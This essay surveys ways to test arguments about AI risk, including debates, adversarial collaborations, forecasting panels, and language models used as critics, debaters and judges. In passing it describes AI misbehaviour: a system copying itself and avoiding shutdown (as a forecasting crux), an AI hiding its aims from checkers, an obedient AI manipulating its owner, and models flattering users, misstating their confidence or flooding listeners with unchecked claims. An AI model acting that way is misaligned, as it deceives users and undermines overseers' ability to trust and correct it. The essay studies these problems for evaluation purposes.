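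cousin_it and Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, have used the format twice. In Herd and cousin_it (2026), *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few?*, they asked what would happen if one person, or a handful, controlled a superintelligence that reliably followed orders. They went through about ten rounds in about a month and published while still in disagreement.

cousin_it argued from history that the more absolute and unaccountable a ruler's power is, the worse the subjects fare. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so the size of the power gap seems to matter more than the ruler's character. A wise AI adviser would not help, because rulers want advisers who agree with them. Spreading AI widely would be safer, since a virus that one person makes in a basement can meet a cure that somebody else's AI designs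 in another basement.

Herd replied that past rulers behaved badly largely because they feared rivals. He argued that someone with total and permanent security would have no such fear, and that most people wish others more good than harm, so secure power "probably purifies". He put the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%. He thought giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world would be worse, because somebody vicious would eventually use one.

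The revisions seem to have made the statements stronger. In one statement, cousin_it raises the objection that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone's labor the way Leopold did, and answers that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labor either. But Herd came to think that the two of them had mostly been making separate points rather than disagreeing. cousin_it was arguing against putting an elite in charge, and Herd was arguing against giving everyone an AI that could seize power. A person can accept both arguments, and cousin_it and Herd would each rather build neither kind of system.

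The clearest progress came after publication. One reader described cousin_it's position as a bet that defense will beat attack for every dangerous technology that small groups can obtain, since a single exception would be enough for disaster. Herd preferred this to his own wording. Another reader complained that the question mixed several issues, including how fast AI will improve and what abilities each author imagined it having, and suggested asking both authors about wealth taxes instead.

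A few public comments helped Herd find a crux that he had not clearly seen during a month of private revision. He had denied that the question came down to taxes, because he was describing a world with almost unlimited wealth. cousin_it answered that no such world would arrive, because rival powers can use up any amount of resources competing. Herd then saw why they disagreed. He wrote that if he did not expect such abundance, he would agree that leaders would take most of the wealth and leave scraps for everyone else, but he expected the scraps to be enormous.

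### Why did the second exchange go better?

Herd and cousin_it (2026) next took up a more practical question in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They considered how people who want to reduce AI risk should divide their money and effort between alignment and slowing AI development. They followed the same process and published the result on November 28. They report that this time each convinced the other on many points and their positions moved much closer together.

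The format therefore changed two participants' minds, although it was not meant to. They may have changed their minds because they had practiced, because they knew each other's views, or because this question was easier to compromise on. A budget can be split in any proportion, but someone who thinks that absolute power purifies can't easily meet halfway with someone who thinks it corrupts. Two exchanges between the same two people aren't enough to separate these explanations. Their agreement doesn't show that they found errors either, since people can also converge by giving up a correct position.

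A private exchange that takes weeks can come too late to improve the public argument. By the time the second exchange appeared, Alexander had published an essay on a related question and others had replied to it.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. The best-known example on AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. All of the concerned participants were specialists in relevant fields, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, discussing and forecasting.

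The gap between them barely narrowed. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute found little sign that the participants had been careless or had misunderstood one another. This counts against the view that the hostility of debate is the main obstacle to agreement, because the participants had weeks to talk and weren't competing to win.

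They also looked for short-term cruxes, questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

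The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions that would most change the concerned participants' minds tended to be about progress in alignment research. The skeptics cared more about evidence on lethal technologies and on AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. A debate about alignment research could therefore shift the views of concerned listeners a great deal without changing those of skeptics.

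The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The two groups would look like opposites in a debate on a motion with a deadline of 2100, but like near allies if the motion covered the next thousand years.

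### Forecasting Carlsmith's premises one by one

Forecasters can also examine an argument without anyone defending or attacking it. Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and estimate the probability of each of its six premises. Carlsmith published the results in 2023, and the forecasters' estimate of the overall risk was well below his.

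Separate estimates show which premises the forecasters doubt, so a later debate could begin there. They do not show whether the doubts are justified. A forecaster who gives the third premise a 20% probability may have found a flaw in it or may just find it hard to believe, and no opponent asks the forecaster to explain the estimate.

Organizers also need to be careful when combining estimates, because the median answers to each question can together imply a view that most of the group rejects. For example, three forecasters might judge an argument with two premises. The first gives the premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, the second gives them 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% to both. Their probabilities for the whole argument are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those two medians gives 25%. Organizers should therefore publish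 each forecaster's own total alongside the medians.

### A king, two knights and a fool

Live events can also be run without a contest. Nathan Young, who organizes events on forecasting and AI, has tried several ways to stop debaters from worrying about how they look. At The Curve, a conference on AI, Young moderated two debates more firmly than usual and gave each speaker blocks of time to control the conversation. Kokotajlo debated the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and Ball debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. Young found both debates decent but unspectacular, and thought they took too long to reach the main disagreement. Ball and Weil said they had not really understood each other's position beforehand. Exchanging short statements before the event might have solved this problem.

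Young then took status away from the debaters by turning the event into a game. At LessOnline, a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it, and a fool asked questions, all in about ten minutes. The knights seemed less attached to their positions than debaters in other short contests. A fool would also be useful in a test of a long argument, because he can ask the simple questions that an expert would be embarrassed to raise.

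The most successful experiment was a noncompetitive panel on the future of the Democratic Party. Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs LessOnline, asked all the questions and decided who spoke and when to move on, while Young protected his time for questioning. Young concluded that having a well-informed investigator who keeps pressing for answers matters more than the format. The evidence is one organizer's impressions, with no record of whether anyone's beliefs improved. His conclusion does fit the COVID-19 debate, where well-prepared judges could question both sides.

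In the "anti-debate" of April 2026, Kokotajlo and Ball each argued the other's case and attacked his own, then had to look for a synthesis or a new solution. This sequence lets each speaker name the weakest part of his own case, which few debaters would otherwise do. The question was framed less carefully, as if the only options were for government to regulate advanced AI or to leave it to the market and technology executives. Boeree called the format experimental and reported no change in either man's view. She also invited viewers to pick a winner by asking whom they had found more compelling.

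### Finding the largest disagreement first

Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving talked for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, with no motion and no judge. Irving proposed AI debate in 2018 and is now chief scientist at a new organization called Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky proposed that they first take turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. The listener would hold a hand near the floor for slight disagreement and high for strong disagreement. They would explore a subject in depth only after this survey.

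The method worked within about a minute, when Yudkowsky said that today's human institutions, or any much like them, probably couldn't align superintelligence, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. They moved on to Resolution's plans, then spent much of the session on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Teams preparing an alignment debate could benefit from running this survey first, because most debates choose a motion before anyone knows whether it captures the largest disagreement.

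A show of hands reveals how much people disagree, but not why. Two people may disagree strongly about institutions because one is pessimistic about governments or because the other expects alignment to be technically easy. Yudkowsky said at the start that resolving all the participants' disagreements within the hour was impossible. A survey can only identify the large disagreement about institutions and alignment, and there is no quick way to test it.

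In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, expecting a debate. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of the critics who had complained that warnings of catastrophe were unfalsifiable. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on much more than he expected. Patel began by describing Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that misaligned AIs would probably be in control within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. A rival debater might have preferred to attack Patel's version of the claim.

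Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI would soon improve itself very rapidly without much more computing power. In such a "software-only singularity", AI systems find more efficient research methods, which produce better AI systems, which find still better methods. Erdil thought there was a 10–20% chance of this within three years, and Kokotajlo thought it was more than 50% likely. Both said the difference was not huge and that a serious plan was needed either way.

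Odds show more clearly how far apart Kokotajlo and Erdil were. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for such an explosion as in one that isn't. If he started at 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups ended at 20% and 0.12% on their own question, and closing that gap would take evidence about 200 times as likely under one view as under the other. Kokotajlo and Erdil may have agreed so easily partly because they started closer together.

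Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions that a listener can check. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. But he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Another crux was whether future AIs will treat people well once they greatly outnumber and outthink them, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. This disagreement is much older than the podcast. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd writes that one side points out that language models understand human values surprisingly well, and the other replies that more general AI will be very different. He had not yet found a record of anyone taking the debate further.

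### Why keep an opponent?

The Herd and cousin_it exchange on who should control AI also shows what friendly partners can miss. Its question presupposed that the AI would obey its owner. A reader objected that an AI trained to obey, with only a rough grasp of human values, might manipulate its owner and eventually replace people. If so, whether AI can be made to obey at all may matter more than whether it has one owner or many. An attacking team would have had good reason to open with this objection.

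Herd left an opening for criticism in a footnote, where he wrote that he would be undecided between concentrating AI and spreading it widely if he were not worried about badly misaligned AI. His concern was that more owners would mean more chances for someone to create one. His position therefore depends on the risk of misalignment, which the debate's question assumed away. cousin_it's final statement does not address this. A hostile reader looks for this kind of dependence, but it was still in a footnote after ten rounds of cooperative revision.

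Partners can also stop too early. When the comments finally reached the question of whether competition would prevent abundance, Herd asked for concrete scenarios. cousin_it replied that the statement had already covered the argument and that they had both said what they had to say. That was a reasonable way to end a voluntary conversation, but it left the most important step only partly examined. Under cross-examination, cousin_it would have had to explain why rivals would not spend even 1% of a vastly larger economy on everyone else, and Herd would have had to explain why any ruler who spent that much would not lose to one who didn't.

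Politeness creates a similar risk. Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree that their probabilities were not far apart, yet Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development. The difference between 20% and 50% could determine whether someone supports a pause, and an opponent would have had more reason to argue over it. The experiments with AI critics also suggest that opposition is useful, since the critics helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions.

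Written exchanges can also be adversarial. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander promised to impugn Pinker's honor after answering his arguments. Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, because every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his case requires only that this trend continue past the human level. He then compared Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 with what later models could do. One question in dispute in 2022, for example, was whether larger models would learn to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do easily.

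In writing, Pinker can take a month to answer old quotations and readers can check the originals, whereas on a stage he would have had seconds to answer each one and the audience could not have looked up its context. Much of what people dislike about debate, including time pressure and the reward for charm, comes from performing live and would disappear in a written contest. Debaters would still have an incentive to hide errors in their own case, and only a format without a winner can address that part of the objection.

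The control with planted errors could compare the two approaches. Organizers would give the same altered arguments to opposing teams and to pairs who revise statements together, allow both the same number of hours, and count the planted errors each group found. Agreement between partners would be a poor measure, because they could agree after both missing an error.

A reader of Young's account suggested combining the approaches. A panel of experts would first use the Delphi method, in which people give written estimates, see one another's reasons and revise, to produce a report on what they agree about. They would then debate only their remaining disagreements, but the agreed part could still contain a mistake that the whole panel shares. The reader also suggested letting outside experts who strongly reject the report debate the panel, and they would be the best people to search the agreed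 part for errors.

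## Can language models test the argument instead?

It can be hard to recruit people who strongly reject an expert report and have time to search it for errors. A language model is a cheap substitute that can produce arguments for or against almost any statement on request. A single model could criticize the written argument, several models could debate it, or models could help human teams prepare.

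### One model as critic

The organizers start with the numbered premises and definitions that human teams would also need. They give a model one step at a time, with the rest of the argument for context, and ask for the strongest objection, any unstated assumption and the probability that the step is sound. They repeat the request in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They also repeat it with models from other companies. A person checks each objection. This method can cover every inference in a text as long as Carlsmith's report, which no live debate has time to do.

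Several groups have planted errors to measure how well models find them, as in the proposed control for human debates. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they often missed different ones.

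All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A hidden premise is also missing from the text. Shapira's written claim at LessOnline assumed several competing centers of power without saying so, and a challenger found that assumption by questioning him.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similar results for other fields. The two best systems caught 77% and 81% of planted errors in machine-learning papers, and 71% and 61% in astrophysics papers. One system caught 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics by writing and running small programs to check the numbers. The reviewers built on openly available models found fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors.

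Errors in prose can be harder to find because they may depend on passages that are far apart, as when a term changes meaning. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a system that keeps a running summary as it reads. The system found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than the same models did without it, but hardly any more of the errors in mathematical symbols. An alignment argument consists mostly of prose, so organizers should not rely on a model that reads each paragraph in isolation.

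Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a long argument. Suppose one of an argument's 50 steps is false, and a critic has a 70% chance of flagging it and a 10% chance of flagging each sound step. The critic will flag about five sound steps on average (49 × 0.1), so most of its objections will be wrong. It is still useful, because judges who check the roughly six steps it flags have a 70% chance of checking the false one, compared with 12% if they pick six steps at random. At least one of three independent critics with the same error rates would flag the false step 97% of the time, but together they would also flag about 13 sound steps.

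These figures hold only if a person can tell a real error from a false alarm, and an obfuscated argument prevents that. Planted errors are also unusually easy to confirm, because the person who planted them knows the answer. A model that objects to Carlsmith's third premise may only be repeating a published review from its training data. The objection could still be right, but it would not be new.

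### Whose argument is it?

A language model is of little use as a critic if it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with what its user appears to believe. Organizers can measure sycophancy by submitting an argument three times, as the user's own work, as a rival's work and with no author named, and comparing the responses. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes Syco-Bench, a test that includes a similar comparison and scores how much a model favors a user's idea over somebody else's.

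*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each dispute to a model in four ways, varying which party is "me" and which is "them", and whose story comes first. The next table applies this design to a dispute over one premise, using invented figures for the probability that the model sides with the person defending it.

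| The user is | Defender's case comes first | Critic's case comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The defender | 80% | 70% |
| The critic | 50% | 40% |

If each put their own case first, a defender would get an answer 80% in their favor and a critic would get one 60% in theirs, so both could truthfully report that the model's answer favored their side. The four answers in the table average 60% for the defender. The bias from changing the user's side is 30 points, and the bias from changing the order of the cases is 10.

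Blinding is another remedy. The user can call the parties "A" and "B" and claim no connection to either, or the model can pass a version without the labels to a fresh copy of itself and use that copy's answer. Blinding works less well for famous arguments, since a model may recognize Yudkowsky's reasoning without his name on it. Organizers can check by asking the model to guess the author. If it guesses correctly, they can paraphrase the argument, but then someone has to confirm that the paraphrase makes the same argument.

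A model asked for a flaw will nearly always supply one, so organizers should also reverse the prompt and ask for the best defense of the same step. They can also ask in separate conversations for the probability that a premise is true and the probability that it is false. If the answers are 70% and 55%, they add up to 125%, and the extra 25 points must come from the wording.

Models defer to users most readily when they have the least reason for confidence. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found more sycophancy on questions that models had first answered wrongly, although they also abandoned some correct answers. Reasoning before answering reduced sycophancy, but it can also hide it, because a model may give plausible reasons for the answer its user wanted. Premises about future AI can't be checked against known answers, so models may be especially easy to sway on them.

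*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares an answer endorsed by a verified outside source with the same answer endorsed by a user who claims expertise, and argues that the two kinds of deference are not interchangeable. A prompt that stops a model from flattering its user might still leave it deferring just as much to a famous researcher. The source's nationality can matter too. According to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Germani and Spitale found in 2025 that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when told that they came from "a person from China" than when no source was given.

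These methods remove only the influence of labels, order and wording. A model may still favor one side of the argument itself, and averaging over prompts won't reveal that.

### What a proof checker can do

Models are also fairly good critics of mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors, compared with 21.1% for the best system when the benchmark first appeared. These errors were accidental, so the test is better evidence about real mistakes than one with planted errors.

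Mathematicians can also use a much stricter method: they write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, and the program catches a false step however long the proof is. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly. A proof checker could have rejected the faulty proof, but the researchers would still have had to find the definition they needed.

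Software could confirm in the same way that Carlsmith's conclusion follows from his six premises, or that the six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, but nobody disputes either point. The third premise is about how hard it is to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways. To formalize it, someone would have to define seeking power, decide which ways are unintended and choose whether to measure difficulty in money, time or failed attempts. People who disagree about the premise would probably disagree about those definitions too. Even if they agreed on the definitions, the premise would not be provable, because its truth depends on what engineers discover.

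### Models arguing with each other

In a debate between language models, the organizers give two models the same motion, text and definitions and assign sides at random. The models write their opening statements at the same time, then answer each other under a word limit. A third model, from a different company, judges the transcript without knowing which model argued which side. The organizers then swap the sides and repeat the debate many times. One small website offers a simpler version in which two models argue random sides of a question, the reader votes before and after the debate, and the site reveals which model took which side only after the second vote.

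Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five methods of debate between several models on nine benchmarks. None consistently did better than simpler methods with one model, even when the debate methods used more computing power. The experiments that measured judges' accuracy when models debated also gave mixed results.

A debater that can tell when it is losing would be valuable because it could report which of its arguments had failed. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested ten models for this ability in 60 debates on public policy. The models privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Their average estimate rose from 72.9%, before they had seen any opposing argument, to 83.3% after the last speech. Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%. In 61.7%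 of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

Even when models debated copies of themselves and the prompt gave their chance of winning as exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1%. Instructions to consider why the opponent might win helped more, limiting the rise to about 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 in most of the other debates. These models were from early 2025 or before. Earlier research found that college debaters also overestimated their chances, putting them at about 65% on average. Organizers should not treat a debater's confidence as evidence for its case, whether the debater is a person or a model.

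Prasad and Nguyen also tried juries of models. Different models reached different verdicts on the same debate, and the same model sometimes contradicted itself. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the motions to be balanced.

### Persuasion without comprehension

A model that argues well may still judge arguments poorly. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators, who did not know that some debaters were models, marked whether each argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and how strong the argument was. Four other models did the same task.

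The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators' agreement with one another on the quality of the arguments was 0.86. None of the models averaged more than about 0.3 with the annotators. The models' verdicts also often contradicted their own scores. They chose the player whose arguments they had rated higher as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

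De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models could debate persuasively without understanding the debate, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a labeling task. A model could understand an argument and still apply the labels differently, and the annotators agreed much less about who had won (0.41). The models are also old. But the results do support testing a model's judging ability separately instead of inferring it from the quality of its speeches.

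In their audience experiment, listeners heard the debates read by similar synthetic voices. Those who did not know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 35% for those who knew or had been warned. Each group had only five people. If the difference is real, listeners may examine an argument more carefully when they suspect that a machine wrote it, or they may just be prejudiced against it.

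### A rehearsal for the Cambridge Union

In February 2026 the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, debated whether AI should be allowed to make decisions about human life. The Union announced three speakers for each side, including places for two students, in *THB AI Should Be Allowed To Make Decisions About Human Life*. One student speaker simulated the whole event in advance and described the method in *Simulating a Cambridge Union Debate With Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026).

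The program collected each speaker's published work, where there was any, and used it to imitate their views and style. A model then wrote the six speeches in order, with access to all the earlier speeches. Other models supplied interruptions and replies, and a model judged the debate at the end. Each run cost about $8 to $12. The program varied the evidence and the speaking order between runs to show which arguments recurred.

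At first the opposition, which argued for caution, won every run. The student reports 15 of these runs in one place and 20 in another. The judges' explanations tended to praise the cautious conclusion instead of comparing the arguments, so the student suspected that the models favored caution about AI before reading the debate.

The student changed the program to replace names and sides with "Team A" and "Team B" and to judge each debate again with the labels swapped. The student also told the judges to reward direct replies to the other side and not to treat caution as a virtue. After these changes, the side in favor of AI won some debates, but not most.

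This doesn't prove that the new verdicts were more accurate. Nobody knew who deserved to win the simulated debates, and the student kept adjusting the judges until the results seemed reasonable. Labels like "Team A" also can't hide which side a speech supports. One could test the judges for a preference for caution by giving them pairs of equally well-argued debates on neutral subjects, in which only one side recommends caution.

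The models were more useful for listing claims and recording which ones the other side had answered. At first, the program found many rebuttals by the opposition but almost none against it, until the student told it to look for both. It eventually sorted 609 claims from 24 simulated debates into 38 groups. The results could show a human team which objections it will probably face and which of its arguments nobody has answered.

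The student wrote the account before the real debate and planned to compare the two. Neither the account nor the Union's announcement gives the result of the vote, so the prediction remains unchecked.

### Three models that agreed about catastrophe

Several models can also be questioned separately, though their agreement may not mean as much as agreement among several experts. A retired software developer presented a theory to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini this way in the winter of 2024–25. The theory was that people who succeeded in aligning superintelligence would hand over more and more decisions to it, with each step seeming beneficial, until they could no longer take control back. On this view, better alignment could make disaster more likely by removing people's reasons to be careful.

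The developer asked each model six questions, each time asking for the best case for a position, the best case against it and a final assessment. In a second round, the developer pressed the models on the theory itself. Gemini's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose to 80%, from 30% according to some parts of the developer's account and 40% according to another. ChatGPT's rose from 45% to 55%, and Claude's stayed at 60%.

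This agreement is weak evidence. The models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including years of writing about AI risk. The developer, who put the chance of catastrophe at 75%, also asked them the same leading questions, and the two estimates that changed both rose. Gemini's replies included the line, "You have successfully cornered the logic of my own model." A sycophantic model could have produced the same line for someone with the opposite view.

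The models also agreed less than the developer claimed. The developer reported that all three put the chance of this kind of handover at roughly 85% to 90% if people deployed an aligned superintelligence, but a table in the same account lists about 65% for Claude. Claude also helped write the account, which used its own answers as evidence.

As with repeated debates, agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. When all three agreed, they would be right about 93% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. The true figure for current models is probably in between. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared the planted errors found by three sets of models. Only about a third of the errors found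 by at least one set were found by all three. This suggests that models differ considerably when they search for errors, but it does not show how independent their opinions about the future are.

The developer could have tested the models' independence by having another person press fresh copies just as hard toward optimism. If Gemini had then dropped to 10%, its original 80% would have been weak evidence about AI. The questioning still produced a useful demand to say what would make people stop delegating before it was too late. Either debate team could take up that question without giving the models' estimates any weight.

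### Can models beat people in a debate?

Models can now argue at least as persuasively as most human debaters. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 Oxford-style debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and other aspects of presentation, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Newer models would probably do better.

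Another group built a system in 2025 for full policy debates, with cross-examinations and rebuttals. Teams of model agents search a large collection of debate evidence, write the speeches and criticize one another's drafts. The system consistently won simulated debates against human-written cases, and expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence. But an AI judge decided those debates, which makes the wins less convincing. In de Wynter and Yuan's experiment, model judges chose the second player, usually an AI, in 62% of debates, while human annotators did so in 37%.

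The largest comparison used private conversations instead of debates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people exchange messages about British policy with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

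AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

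This is flooding, the tactic that limits on claims are meant to prevent in policy debate. A model in a public debate about AI risk would need such a limit even more than a person would. The debate would also include an opponent who could challenge the model's false claims, and the participants in these conversations had no such opponent.

Persuading people of a position does not show that it is true. Suppose a model moves one audience 12 points toward Carlsmith's third premise and a similar audience 9 points away from it. Most of each shift comes from the model's skill. Only the three-point difference could reflect the strength of the case, and it could also come from chance or from what the audiences already believed.

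Persuasion also doesn't mean that people have learned something lasting. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A vote taken right after a debate could overstate the debate's lasting influence just as much.

### Models as assistants to human teams

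Before a debate, each team could give its case to a private model and ask for objections in several ways. The team would discard the weak ones, look for answers to the rest and practice cross-examination against the model. Another model would check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, and a team member would read the passage before anyone used it on stage. The debaters would still decide what to argue and be responsible for every claim.

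One writer on alignment asks language models for counterarguments and finds that most are poor but some are good. Asking repeatedly in different words helps. The writer has also had conversations with well-informed people that missed objections that seemed obvious afterwards, because the discussion had gone elsewhere. A model that can produce 50 objections in a few minutes is useful for that problem, even if 45 of them are bad.

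The idea predates today's chatbots. Fortune (2019) reported on a Cambridge Union debate about whether AI would do more harm than good, in which IBM's AI system Project Debater assisted the human teams on both sides. The audience of 300 preferred the team arguing that AI would not do more harm than good. Because the system helped both teams, the result doesn't show how useful its help was.

Practice with a model can also train the wrong skill. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 elite debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were not clearly more persuasive. A team testing an alignment argument should practice finding and answering objections. Making more claims would only give the judges more to check.

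Language models can miss citations that do not support the claims attached to them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this with legal claims. The models nearly always noticed when the citation was to the wrong case. When it was to the right case but to a passage that did not support the claim, they caught only 37% to 61% of the hardest examples from court opinions. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same subject. A team could easily get past such a check by citing a real experiment for a result that the experiment did not show.

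If both teams use the same model, they may both be unprepared for any objection it doesn't generate. Requiring the teams to use models from different companies would reduce this problem, as would giving each team a human critic who works without a model.

### How do human teams and models compare?

| | Human teams | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 for the two judges of the COVID-19 debate | $8 to $12 for each simulated Cambridge debate |
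| Repeatability | The same people remember the first debate | Many fresh runs are possible until the company changes or withdraws the model |
| Coverage | A few disputed steps | Every written step, but omissions are easy to miss |
| Independence | People may share employers, friends and assumptions | Models share much of their training text, and runs of one model share nearly everything |
| Conflict of interest | People have jobs and reputations at stake, which they can declare | Companies that profit from AI train most of the best models |
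| Accountability | Judges sign their decisions and can answer questions later | Nobody answers for a verdict unless a named person adopts it |

The cost difference is very large. Prasad and Nguyen paid $13 for all the model use in their experiments, which included 240 debates, or about five cents per debate. But people still have to check the output, and in a serious test of an alignment argument their time would probably cost far more than the models.

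Companies that train language models have an unusual conflict of interest here, because the argument is about their own products. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could influence contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company might want its model to reassure people about AI, or to sound responsible by stressing the dangers. The simulated Cambridge judges seemed to prefer caution, so the bias does not necessarily favor the industry.

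Organizers can use models from several companies and publish the prompts. They could also add an openly available model, which outsiders could rerun even after a company has withdrawn its own. Such models did poorly in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, however, so adding one might make the results much less accurate.

Alignment also poses a specific problem, because one of the questions in dispute is whether an AI system could hide its aims from the people who check it. A system that was doing so would have reason to call the argument for danger weak, so its reassuring verdict would be poor evidence. A specific objection from the same system would be much more useful, because a person could check it without trusting the system.

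Models' explanations for their verdicts do not solve this. Prasad and Nguyen compared the confidence figures models stated publicly with those in their private written reasoning. Where the reasoning contained a number, the two did not match in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the experiment. Human judges can also give reasons that did not decide their vote, but other people can question the judges.

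### A procedure that uses both

The most promising arrangement gives models the search for possible errors and gives people the decision about which errors are real.

1. The organizers write the argument as numbered steps with definitions. They send it to the people who defend it, who confirm that the wording is fair.
2. At least three models from different companies review every step without the author's name. For each step, the organizers ask separately for the best objection, the best defense and anything that must be true but is missing from the text.
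3. The same models review copies of the argument with planted errors. The organizers record how many errors each model finds and how many unaltered steps it flags.
4. Specialists from both sides sort the objections. They restate the serious ones in their own words, check the sources and add any that the models missed.
5. Models debate each serious objection several times, with sides and labels swapped. The organizers ignore the winners and collect the replies, which both human teams then receive.
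6. The human teams debate the two or three objections that would change the conclusion most. Human judges estimate each premise before and after, without seeing any model's estimate.
7. The organizers publish the prompts, the model versions, every objection and the judges' reasons. A named person takes responsibility for the final report.

Most of the human work comes in the fourth step. If the argument has 50 steps and three models each answer three questions about every step, the specialists would receive 450 answers, many of them repetitive or wrong. They will be tempted to discard objections that sound naive, but some of those may concern an assumption that everyone in the field shares. To guard against this, the organizers could pick 20 rejected objections at random and ask someone from outside the field to argue for them.
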